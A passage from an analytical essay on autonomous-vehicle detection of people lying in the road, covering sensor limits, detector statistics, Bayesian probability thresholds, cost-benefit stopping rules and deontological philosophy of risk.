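Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) got round this in *Fallen person detection for autonomous driving* by making composite images from 218 images of fallen people and 1,820 of roads. Their software placed a fallen person in a road scene, reduced the differences in appearance between the two images, and cleaned up the pixels around the person's outline. They trained a detector on the composites and tested it on 2,561 real images of people lying on roads at two sites. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more people without adding false boxes, rose from 0.528 to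 0.815 at one site and from 0.543 to 0.753 at the other.

That is a large gain, but the test images all showed fallen people. A detector in a working car processes millions of images with no fallen person in them, and any of these could trigger a false alarm.

Fallen people are easier to film away from traffic. *VFP290K* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides about 290,000 images of them, intended for uses such as CCTV, security and health care. *Vision-Based Fallen Person Detection for the Elderly* (2017) describes a system that was over 91 per cent accurate in two large tests with volunteers. It finds a person in the image, uses a pair of cameras to locate the body's joints in three dimensions, and compares their positions with the ground. It fails if the first step misses the person. The designers also hoped to reduce false alarms by adding a robot to observe the scene actively, which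 could take longer than the few seconds a car has.

The most direct comparison of poses comes from farming. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues filmed people in orchards from a tractor and a pickup truck, using a mannequin for falls and for bodies lying in the vehicle's path. They tested four detectors on people in typical poses, such as standing or crouching, and in unusual ones (falling, lying down or standing on a ladder). The scores below are detection rates, in per cent, averaged across a range of false-alarm rates and of standards for how closely the detector's box must fit the person.

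| Detector | Typical poses | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| RPN+BF (urban pedestrian detector) | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| MS-CNN (urban pedestrian detector) | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| DetectNet (off-the-shelf detector) | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| MFC (the team's own) | 62.7 | 41.1 |

Part of the difficulty is the shape of the box, which is about twice as tall as it is wide for a standing person but wider than it is tall for a fallen one. MFC had 25 templates for boxes of different shapes and sizes, including five that the team added for unusual poses. But RPN+BF used the same template shapes and still did badly, so shape can't be the whole explanation.

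The number of examples probably matters too. MFC scored 13.0 on unusual poses when the team trained it only on the orange grove, where about 1 in 17 images of people showed an unusual pose. It scored 37.6 when they trained it only on the apple orchard, where about 1 in 6 did, although it did slightly worse on typical poses. The apple images included people on ladders, who count as unusual but are upright, so this isn't a clean test for people lying down.

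Detectors have improved since 2017, but a pedestrian's pose still affects how well they work. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. With a confidence cut-off of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 per cent of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with their legs apart or bent. It was about 21 points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden. The study did not examine people lying down, but if leg position affects detection this much, lying flat probably has a larger effect.

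The study also covered only people whose bounding boxes were more than 60 pixels tall. Someone who is 60 pixels tall when standing is only about 9 pixels tall when lying across the road at the same distance. A minimum height sensibly excludes people too distant to label accurately, but it also excludes people lying down who would be close enough to include if they were standing.

### A low shape in the dark

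Lidar has trouble recognising a person lying in the road because few of its beams hit the body. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, which puts them 21 cm apart at 60 metres. At that distance, about eight rows hit a standing adult, but only one or two hit someone lying down, whose body rises perhaps 25 cm above the road. Someone lying across the lane returns about ten points, and someone lying along it returns three or four.

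The software then has to separate those points from the road. A common method fits a surface to the lowest points and discards every point close to it. A 10 cm margin leaves much of the body, but a 30 cm margin, which an engineer might choose to allow for uneven roads and noisy measurements, removes all the points on the person.

Radar can also miss objects that keep still. It measures speed directly, and manhole covers, signs and bridges all show the same speed as the ground. Designers often filter out stationary echoes to prevent constant false alarms, but this can also remove the faint echo of a motionless person. If any of that echo remains but appears only intermittently, tracking software may discard it.

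Darkness mainly affects the cameras, because lidar and radar emit their own signals. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* reported on 2025 tests by the American motoring organisation AAA. At about 25 mph after dark, emergency braking systems failed to detect an adult dummy about 40 per cent of the time. That was a big improvement on 2019, when no car could reliably avoid the dummy at night. High-visibility clothing made some cars worse at detecting it.

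AAA was testing driver assistance, and robotaxis usually have more sensors, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't apply to them. There are few public results for driverless cars facing someone on the ground. IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, from a US safety institute funded by insurers, describes two standard tests of ordinary cars in which a dummy crosses the road with moving legs and one in which it stands still near the edge of the lane. None has a dummy lying down. This matters because, as AAA's Greg Brannon told Streetsblog USA, carmakers have become good at passing the standard tests, but their systems do less well in other situations.

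At very short range, the car itself blocks its sensors' view. For example, a lidar 1.9 metres above the road and 2 metres behind the front edge of a 1-metre-high bonnet would miss a person lying within about 1.7 metres of the bumper, because any beam that clears the bonnet would pass over a body 25 cm high. A standing adult in the same place would still be visible. Extra sensors low on the bumper can cover the area in front, but not the space under the car. The Cruise car's bodywork hid much of the woman in San Francisco in this way.

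### Obstacles without names

The car's software could check whether anything is in the road ahead and treat whatever it finds as an obstacle, so it may not need to recognise a person.

A classifier usually has a fixed list of categories and is unreliable on objects outside them. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 datasets for testing whether software can detect such objects. One of them, RoadObstacle21, labels the road as normal and every object on the road ahead as an obstacle. Software can take a similar approach with lidar by dividing the space ahead into small cells and marking a cell as occupied when enough points fall inside it above the road surface. Another dataset, CODA, was built partly from clusters of lidar points that an object detector could not classify, which people then checked by hand. A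 car could use such clusters as a warning while driving.

This helps someone lying down because the car can still detect them even if it labels them wrongly. But it can't restore points that a ground filter has already removed, and there is little evidence that it works at night. RoadObstacle21 has 327 test images in clear daylight and only 55 taken at night or in snow.

Tests also tend to miss people lying down. Pedestrian datasets contain few of them, and obstacle datasets may leave people out because they are a familiar category. For example, the Fishyscapes benchmark uses images from an older collection of road hazards but removes those in which the hazard is a child. Vistas-NP, by contrast, removes every image containing a person from the training data and uses those 11,167 images to test whether software notices people it has no category for.

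A car that stops for anything in its path will stop needlessly for plastic bags, flattened cardboard boxes and piles of leaves. Pezzementi and colleagues noted that lidar alone can't distinguish people from some plants that a tractor should drive over. A tractor that stopped for both would be safe but of little use in an orchard full of tall weeds.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives 200 km a day and meets a low, dark object it can't identify once every 100 km. The fleet meets 2,000 of these objects a day. If 1 in 10,000 is a person, the fleet will encounter someone lying in the road about every five days. If the cars stop for every object, they will make 9,999 unnecessary stops for each necessary one.

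These numbers are invented, but the false-alarm rates in research can be even higher. Pezzementi and colleagues evaluated their detectors at rates from 1 false detection per 10 images to 1 per 1,000. At their camera's 7.5 images a second, even the stricter rate means a false detection about every two minutes. Requiring several detections in a row would reduce the rate, but it would also remove some of the faint, intermittent detections of a person on the ground.

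Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping, and it gives the car time to collect better evidence. When the distance to an object halves, about four times as many lidar beams hit it.

### What a label throws away

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It can be written as:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the object is a person than if it is something else. Suppose a low, dark object has a 1 in 10,000 probability of being a person before the sensors measure it in any detail, so the odds are 1 to 9,999. The sensors then produce a reading with a likelihood ratio of 50. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

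Suppose that among a million such objects, 100 are people. If half the people and 1 per cent of the other objects produce the reading, it comes from 50 people and 9,999 other objects. The reading is strong evidence of a person, but the object is still almost certainly something else, because people lying in the road are so rare.

A classifier is therefore correct to pick "debris" as the most likely label. But if it passes on only that label, the planner never receives the 0.5 per cent chance that the object is a person, and can't determine whether that chance is high enough to stop for.

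A confidence cut-off can discard information in the same way. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested several detectors, including a small version of the general-purpose YOLOv12. It missed 6 per cent of pedestrians when they kept all its boxes, and 62 per cent when they kept only boxes scoring at least 0.75. The detector had therefore produced a box for most of the people it missed at the higher cut-off, though some of the low-scoring boxes may have been lucky guesses.

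Discarding the 0.5 per cent matters more when further evidence arrives. Suppose a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, also produces a reading that is 50 times more likely if the object is a person than if it is not. If the software has kept the 0.5 per cent, the probability rises to 20 per cent. If it has started again from 1 in 10,000, the probability is 0.5 per cent. Uber's software lost information in a similar way in Tempe, when it dropped the woman's tracking history each time her label changed. The calculation assumes that the two readings are independent. Software that treated fifty images of the same shadow from the same camera as separate evidence would soon calculate a probability close to 100 per cent that the shadow was a person.

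The starting probability should also depend on the circumstances. Suppose 25 per cent of low, dark objects appear at night, but 80 per cent of people lying in the road do. The starting probability at night is then 3.2 in 10,000, and the first reading raises it to about 1.6 per cent. The Japanese figures aren't a direct measure of the 80 per cent, because they count collisions, and drivers are more likely to hit someone they can't see in the dark. Losing sight of a pedestrian who was in view two seconds ago should raise the starting probability far more than nightfall does.

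Passing on every probability helps only if the numbers are roughly right. A network trained on very few examples of people lying down may assign "person" a probability of 0.001 per cent when Bayes' rule would give 0.5 per cent. To correct that, engineers need enough examples of people on the ground to compare the network's estimates with what the objects turned out to be.

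## How likely must a hazard be before the car should slow down or stop?

A driverless car can either stop for every shape that might be a person or accept some risk of hitting someone. A standard way to choose is to compare expected costs, which are the possible costs multiplied by their probabilities. A car that strictly followed this method, using the US government's dollar values for time and lives, would stop for almost anything. Real cars are much less cautious, and the reasons for this are only partly good.

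### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a shape ahead is a person, f the cost of stopping for nothing, and h the harm that stopping prevents if the shape is a person. A car that stops wastes f whenever the shape is something else, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × f. A car that drives on has an expected cost of p × h. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × h > (1 − p) × f

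Adding p × f to both sides gives p × (f + h) > f, so the car should

stop when p > f ÷ (f + h)

If hitting a person and stopping needlessly were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If hitting a person were 99 times as bad, it would be 1 per cent. When the harm of hitting a person (h) is far larger than the harm of a needless stop (f), the threshold is almost exactly f ÷ h.

Braking can prevent less than the full harm of a collision. If the car is too close to stop in time, braking only reduces the speed of the impact. If it is still far away, braking immediately prevents very little harm, because the car could collect more sensor data first and still stop in time. The formula therefore matters most at the last moment when braking can still prevent the collision.

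### The price of 20 seconds

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes dollar values for both lives and time, which officials use to judge whether road projects are worth their cost. The current version of USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices and $13.7 million in 2024 prices. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. If a million people would each pay $13.70 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average.

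USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants, values travel time at $21.80 per person per hour in 2024 prices and uses an average of 1.52 people per car. California's transport department (Caltrans, 2026) lists the same federal value of time for local personal trips and $28.20 for trips between cities.

The slides include an example comparing the costs of delay and deaths at a railway crossing. The crossing holds up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. The delay costs about $403,000 a year, and the deaths cost $9.59 million a year, about 24 times as much.

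The same prices can be used to calculate when the car should stop. Suppose a needless stop delays one rider by 20 seconds, which costs 12 cents. Suppose also that stopping would prevent a collision that, at the car's current speed, would kill the person half the time. Ignoring nonfatal injuries, the expected cost of the collision, h, is half of $13.7 million, or $6.85 million. The car should then stop if the chance that a person is in its path is above about 1 in 57 million.

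Other costs of stopping raise the threshold. A sudden stop might carry a 1 in 20,000 chance of a rear-end collision costing $20,000, which adds $1 to the expected cost. It might also delay ten following cars.

| Cost of a needless stop | f | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One rider's 20 seconds | $0.12 | 1 in 57 million |
| The same, plus the rear-end risk | $1.12 | 1 in 6.1 million |
| The same, plus 20 seconds for ten cars behind | $2.96 | 1 in 2.3 million |
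| An invented high figure | $100 | 1 in 69,000 |

The dark shape's 0.5 per cent chance of being a person is far above all of these thresholds. Driving on towards it has an expected harm of about $34,000. A car that stops only when the chance is at least 1 per cent behaves as though a needless stop cost about $69,000.

### Why real cars do not stop that readily

Probably no engineer believes that 20 seconds of delay costs $69,000. But a threshold of 1 in 6 million is impractical because current sensors and classifiers can't establish that a shadow has less than that chance of being a person. Checking an estimate that small would take many millions of labelled objects. A car using this threshold would stop for every plastic bag, and perhaps on bare road too, since there is always some chance that its software has missed somebody.

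The calculation also treats each stop as an isolated event. At 50 km/h a car covers a kilometre in 72 seconds, so one 20-second stop per kilometre makes the journey 28 per cent longer. Ten stops per kilometre reduce the average speed to about 13 km/h. Long before stops became that frequent, drivers behind would swerve round the car, buses and ambulances would get stuck, and riders would go back to driving themselves.

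Losing riders makes travel less safe if driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and driverless cars cause half as many. Each mile that returns to human driving then costs about 7 cents in expected deaths, so a rider who gives up 1,000 driverless miles a year costs about $69. If one needless stop in a hundred makes such a rider leave for a year, that adds 69 cents to the cost of each stop. This raises the threshold from 1 in 6.1 million to about 1 in 3.8 million, still far below 1 per cent.

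So losing riders justifies little extra risk when needless stops are rare, but it matters much more when stops are frequent enough to make the service unusable. An engineer who settles on 1 per cent may just have found the lowest threshold at which false alarms are tolerable. This is a reasonable start, but it makes the risk to pedestrians depend on how good the sensors are. When the sensors improve, the company has to decide whether to use the improvement for safety or for smoother rides.

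### The freezing robot problem

A robot can be too cautious to move through a crowd, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the "freezing robot" problem. The robot predicts where each person might go, and the area each person might occupy grows the further ahead it predicts. In a dense enough crowd, these areas cover every way forward, so the planner rejects every route and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

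*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk, so more accurate prediction alone may not solve the problem. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, so the robot has to go round them, although they would have moved apart to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

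Trautman's solution was to predict how people and the robot would make room for each other. The study covered 488 runs in a university dining hall at its busiest times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so being too cautious about each person separately had made the robot more dangerous as well as slower.

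Pedestrians can also learn to exploit a car that always gives way. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible remedy from game theory. In their model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose between going fast and going slow. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that the car won't, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass.

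The model measures the harm of a collision in seconds of delay. Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each make 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle, and found that the volunteers behaved as if a collision or near miss were only as bad as a three-second delay. By USDOT's dollar values, one statistical life is worth about 72 years of travel time. But the experiment provides little evidence about real danger, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second and a passenger could cut its power at any moment. Soni and Fox expected people to treat a real collision as far worse, perhaps equivalent to millions of seconds of delay.

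Keeping even a very small risk to pedestrians as a bargaining tool is also troubling. Neither approach helps someone lying in the road, who can't make room for the car or let it go first. A car that expects people to move needs some way to recognise those who can't.

Making the software less confident doesn't reliably make a car more cautious either. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tested a planner among pedestrians with different levels of confidence. When the planner overestimated the uncertainty in the pedestrians' movements but underestimated the uncertainty in its own position, it tended to freeze. When it overestimated both, it became aggressive, because the probability of a collision was spread so thinly that every path looked safe. For example, if the software treats a pedestrian as equally likely to be anywhere in a 4-metre stretch,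 a 2-metre-wide path through it has a 50 per cent chance of containing them. Widening the stretch to 40 metres lowers the calculated chance to 5 per cent, even though the pedestrian's position is now less certain.

Freezing remains a problem for driving software. *Patronus* (2026), which proposes a design for handling rare situations on the road, treats it as one of the two main ways cautious planners fail.

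### Slowing down as a middle course

A car can also slow down instead of stopping or carrying on at full speed. The table compares 25 mph with 15 mph, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| | 25 mph | 15 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover 200 metres | 17.9 seconds | 29.8 seconds |
| Stopping distance | 14.5 metres | 6.6 metres |
| Result if a person appears 10 metres ahead | Hits them at about 18 mph | Stops in time |

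Slowing down for 200 metres adds about 12 seconds to the trip, worth 7 cents of one rider's time, and more than halves the stopping distance. Gentle slowing is less likely than an emergency stop to cause a rear-end collision, and the car can speed up again if an unidentified shape turns out to be a bag.

Having the option to slow down raises the probability at which the car should stop. Suppose slowing down prevents 80 per cent of the expected harm and costs 7 cents, while stopping prevents all of it and costs $1.12. Slowing is worthwhile when the chance that a person is present is above about 1 in 76 million. Stopping prevents a further $1.37 million of harm for an extra $1.05, so it is worthwhile only above about 1 in 1.3 million. Without the option of slowing, the car should have stopped at 1 in 6.1 million. These thresholds are still too low for today's software to apply exactly, but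 at higher thresholds too, a car that slows readily needs to stop less often.

However, slowing only postpones the decision about whether to stop. A car that creeps forward without stopping will still run over someone lying in the road. The plan has to include a point by which the car will stop unless it has ruled out that a person is there.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies a similar idea to people hidden behind obstacles. Its planner aims for the outcome it estimates to be most likely, but keeps a fallback that would be safe if someone emerged from a hidden area, so the car can make progress without relying entirely on the road being clear. The method assumes that the software correctly detects everything in view, so it would need to be extended to handle a visible shape that the software can't identify.

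### Driving profiles and rolling stops

Companies rarely publish their thresholds, but Tesla lets customers adjust the balance between caution and speed in Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. InsideEVs described an earlier version with three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. Chill kept a larger distance from the car in front and changed lanes less often. Average and Assertive could roll slowly through stop signs without halting.

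The software allowed a rolling stop only under seven conditions, which Tesla set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022):

- The driver had enabled the function.
- The car was approaching a junction where every road had a stop sign.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It had detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
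- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The rule was explicitly designed to save a few seconds when the danger seemed low. Three seconds of one rider's time are worth less than 2 cents. The rule's weakness was its fifth condition, because a car that had failed to detect a pedestrian would treat the junction as empty. A full stop, which the law requires, gives the car more time to correct that mistake.

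Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars, using a remote software update to disable the function. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with it.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the Model S owner's manual, now lists five speed profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The default, Sloth, keeps the car under the speed limit. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often than Standard, and Mad Max does both even more. The person in the car chooses the profile, but the choice also affects people on the street, who have no say in it.

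Speeding isn't always a deliberate trade of safety for time. In September 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on tests around Brussels by a Belgian road safety group. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones tested. At that speed, it has more than twice as much energy as at 30 km/h. But the car displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the zones, which points more to a failure to apply road signs than to a deliberate trade.

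Tesla's robotaxis face a similar complaint. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

Waymo has changed its cars' behaviour for everyone. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, said it had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it on a crosswalk.

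The article also has evidence that cars lose riders when they drive too cautiously. An extract published by Human Progress describes a San Francisco resident who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. After the change, she had no problem using them there. But Connecticut Public's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, opened with accounts of abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

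These anecdotes don't show whether the change made the cars more dangerous. Waiting several minutes behind a parked car protects nobody, so a more assertive car could save that time at little risk. Pulling away while a pedestrian is still on the crosswalk is dangerous, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed. A company can make its cars less likely to get stuck behind parked cars without making them more likely to pull away too early at crosswalks, provided the software handles the two decisions separately.

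### A trip's schedule and a company's schedule

The decision to slow down or stop should account for the time that riders and other traffic would lose. A company may also have a schedule to meet, such as a launch date or a demonstration for investors. Press reports in 2018 described Uber tuning its test cars for smooth rides before a demonstration to its chief executive. Hard braking makes a ride rough, so pressure for smooth rides can make a company less willing to have its cars stop for uncertain hazards.

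This doesn't establish that the demonstration contributed to the death in Tempe. The NTSB didn't mention the demonstration in its statement of probable cause, and Uber said concern about false alarms was the reason for action suppression, the one-second pause before emergency braking.

A company's schedule could greatly distort the threshold. Suppose the jolt from a needless stop during a demonstration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending a $100 million project. Each such stop then costs the company $100,000 on average, which raises the threshold to 1.4 per cent, about 800,000 times the threshold when a stop only delays a rider by 20 seconds.

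The company could avoid that cost without endangering anyone by postponing the demonstration or holding it on a closed track, whereas a pedestrian has no comparable way to avoid the risk. This is a strong reason to leave the company's deadlines out of f. In practice, though, outsiders would find it hard to tell the two kinds of schedule apart. Ludwick's reasons for making Waymo's cars more assertive included both disruption to other traffic, which burdens the public, and the company's need to expand.

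### Who gains the time and who bears the risk

Even if f includes only the delay to a trip, the rider saves time when the car doesn't slow down or stop, while the person on the road bears most of the risk. The value of a statistical life doesn't determine whether that is fair, because it is based on what people pay to reduce risks to themselves, and someone lying unconscious in the road hasn't agreed to accept a risk so that a stranger can arrive 20 seconds sooner.

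One reply is that most people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so over a lifetime they share both the risks and the benefits. This argument works reasonably well for a commuter who also walks to the shops. It is much weaker for children, people who can't afford robotaxis, and people in places that robotaxis pass through but don't serve.

Another reply is that needless stops also harm people outside the car. They delay buses and ambulances, and they may send riders back to human driving, which endangers pedestrians if human drivers are less safe than the car. These harms justify tolerating some risk, but only as much as it takes to avoid them. They don't justify a faster setting that only gets the rider home earlier.

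A designer could also move some of the risk back to the people who benefit, because formulas of this kind can weigh each person's risk separately. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 traffic scenarios and compared a planner that considered only the car's own risk with one that also considered everyone else's. The second planner raised the car's risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered other road users' scores by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The scenarios were junctions, merges and motorway traffic, so the figures may not apply to pedestrians.

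If only the rider's time is weighed against the risk, such weights would make almost no difference to when the car stops. Counting harm to the pedestrian ten times as heavily would move the threshold from 1 in 57 million to 1 in 570 million, and no existing car can tell those probabilities apart. At official prices, a few seconds of a rider's time are worth so little that they can hardly justify any risk to a pedestrian. The objection is stronger against the thresholds that companies actually use, which may also reflect comfort, expansion plans and the limits of their sensors.

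## Can a duty not to hit people be absolute when the car is never certain?

A comparison of expected costs treats a pedestrian's life as one cost among others, so enough saved time can always outweigh it. At the dollar values the US government uses, one death equals about 113 million delays of 20 seconds. Many people would refuse to trade a life for any number of such delays. This refusal belongs to deontology, a family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. An absolute duty is one that nobody may break, however good the results.

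Philosophers usually discuss absolute duties using examples with known outcomes. A driverless car can only estimate how likely it is to hit someone on a given path, so it is hard to work out what an absolute duty would require of it.

### Any chance, certainty or a threshold

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, set out three ways to apply an absolute duty to an act that might break it. One is to forbid the act whenever the probability of breaking the duty is above zero. A car could then never drive, because someone might always be hidden behind a parked van. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* rejects this as excessive, because it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport despite a small risk of killing a pedestrian.

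The duty could instead forbid only acts that are certain to hit someone, but then it would almost never apply. The car could drive at a dark shape that had a 99 per cent chance of being a person if doing so saved enough time.

The natural way to adapt the duty to uncertainty is to set a threshold, t, for the probability of hitting someone. The car must never take a path that exceeds t, but below t it may weigh the risk against delay and comfort. A planner with a hard limit of 1 per cent follows this kind of rule.

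One objection is that any value of t is arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney (2018) asked why a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable when a 28 per cent chance is forbidden. Tarsney answered by deriving a threshold from a weak principle of rational choice, which rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

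For the dark shape, the possible results from best to worst might be stopping for a person, driving on past debris, stopping for debris, and hitting a person. Stopping gives at least the second-best result only if the shape is a person, and driving on does so only if it is debris. If the chance of a person is 50 per cent or more, stopping is therefore at least as likely as driving on to achieve each result or better. Below 50 per cent, the principle no longer requires the car to stop. Tarsney treated the principle as a minimum and acknowledged that it is too lax for serious duties, such as a judge's duty not to punish the innocent. It is also far too lax to be a car's only rule.

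An absolutist could also forbid only intentional harm. Driving would then be permissible, since drivers rarely intend to hit anyone. But the duty would almost never apply to a driverless car, because its planning software isn't designed to hit pedestrians. It would not have applied to any of the collisions from Tempe to Dallas.

### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) uses an example of two skiers to illustrate a worse problem with thresholds than arbitrariness. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman's moral theory requires killing deliberate attackers to protect others, but absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others by accident. The marksman can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

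Suppose t is 1 per cent and each skier, independently, has a 0.6 per cent chance of being innocent. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Shooting either skier carries a 0.6 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. This is below t, so the rule permits each shot.
2. The chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.994 × 0.994, or 98.8 per cent. Shooting both therefore carries a 1.2 per cent chance of killing at least one innocent person.
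3. This is above t, so the rule forbids shooting both.

If p is the chance that each skier is innocent, the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². When p is small, this is almost twice p. Lowering the limit t doesn't help, because a value of p just below the new limit will still put the pair above it.

If the rule applies only to single shots, as the marksman might reply, it permits killing both skiers with two bullets. But Jackson and Smith also imagined a marksman skilled enough to kill both with one bullet. The rule forbids that shot because it carries a 1.2 per cent risk, though it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

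Under the principle Huemer called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", if it is acceptable to do A whether or not one does B, and to do B whether or not one does A, then it is acceptable to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes acts that interfere with each other, as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. Passing one pedestrian does not interfere in this way with passing another on a different street.

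A fleet repeats the problem on a much larger scale. Suppose the limit is 1 in 5 million per manoeuvre, and every manoeuvre carries a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting someone. Each manoeuvre is within the limit, but the third takes the combined probability over it. Over a billion manoeuvres, the company should expect 100 collisions, and the chance of having none is practically zero. The company therefore knows in advance that its cars will hit people, although no single manoeuvre will exceed the limit. If it has an absolute duty not to hit people knowingly, it apparently can't run the fleet at all. The same reasoning would forbid a city from running buses and ambulances.

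### When safety has lexical priority

The problem also affects rankings of values that aren't duties. In a ranking with lexical priority, no gain in a lower value can outweigh any loss in a higher one. Huemer's examples include the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. A carmaker that promises always to put pedestrians' safety before journey time makes the same kind of commitment.

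If the ranking applies to every probability, the car must minimise the chance of hitting someone and compare journey times only to break ties. If that chance is 1 in a billion when the car stays parked and 2 in a billion when it sets off, it will never set off. If the ranking applies only to certainties, it will never affect what the car does, because the car is never certain. If it applies only above a threshold probability, two choices that are each acceptable can again be unacceptable together.

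*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that lexical priority can still give satisfactory guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method as combining a strict ranking with neglecting very small probabilities. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls such neglect "discounting" and accepts that it lets absolutist theories give enough guidance about risk.

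Discounting very small risks would let the car move, because it would treat a 1 in a billion chance of a collision as zero. But if the software ignores every chance below 1 in 5 million, it ignores the risks that lead to all 100 of the fleet's expected collisions. Pedestrian safety then has absolute priority only when the risk is unusually high.

### Limiting the risk to each person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) replied to Jackson and Smith that a threshold can work if the duty rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 0.6 per cent chance of being killed while innocent, which is below the threshold. No one faces the combined 1.2 per cent chance, so the marksman may shoot both skiers, whether with one bullet or two.

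This answer is attractive for the fleet because the 100 expected collisions are spread over millions of pedestrians, so the risk to any one of them may be tiny. It also fits the common belief that it is acceptable to run a court system that will certainly punish some innocent people, but not to frame one innocent person to improve the system.

However, the original problem returns when the same person faces the risk repeatedly. Suppose a man walks to the shops every day and never rides in a robotaxi. Ten robotaxis pass him on each walk, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting him. After about 27 years, his total risk exceeds 1 per cent. If that is the most risk anyone may impose on him, the passes together are impermissible even though each one was permissible.

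Pruss (2022) described a starker version, in which someone repeatedly pushes the same bystander in front of runaway trolleys to save different people on the track. Each push has a small chance of killing the bystander. By the time the bystander dies, the pushes have saved about 500 people. Yet it seems wrong to push someone to certain death even to save 500.

A limit on the risk to each person also does not account for how many people are at risk. Suppose one path carries a 1.1 per cent chance of hitting a lone pedestrian, and another carries a separate 0.9 per cent chance of hitting each of 20 people at a bus stop. A limit of 1 per cent per person rules out the first path and allows the second, although the second carries about a 17 per cent chance of hitting somebody. Huemer's own example is a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being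 an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random. With a limit of 10 per cent per person, the soldier has to destroy a city.

A defender could add a limit on the expected number of victims. That would resolve the bus stop case, but it would also bring back the totals that the individual approach was meant to avoid.

### Judging plans and policies

Another reply is to apply the limit to a whole plan. If a fleet is allowed at most a 1 per cent chance of ever hitting anyone, and it will make a billion manoeuvres, each manoeuvre can have at most about a 1 in 100 billion chance of hitting someone. No company could show that its cars meet this standard. Huemer made the same point about courts. Even if each jury convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted limit, over millions of trials the chance of convicting at least one innocent person will far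 exceed that limit.

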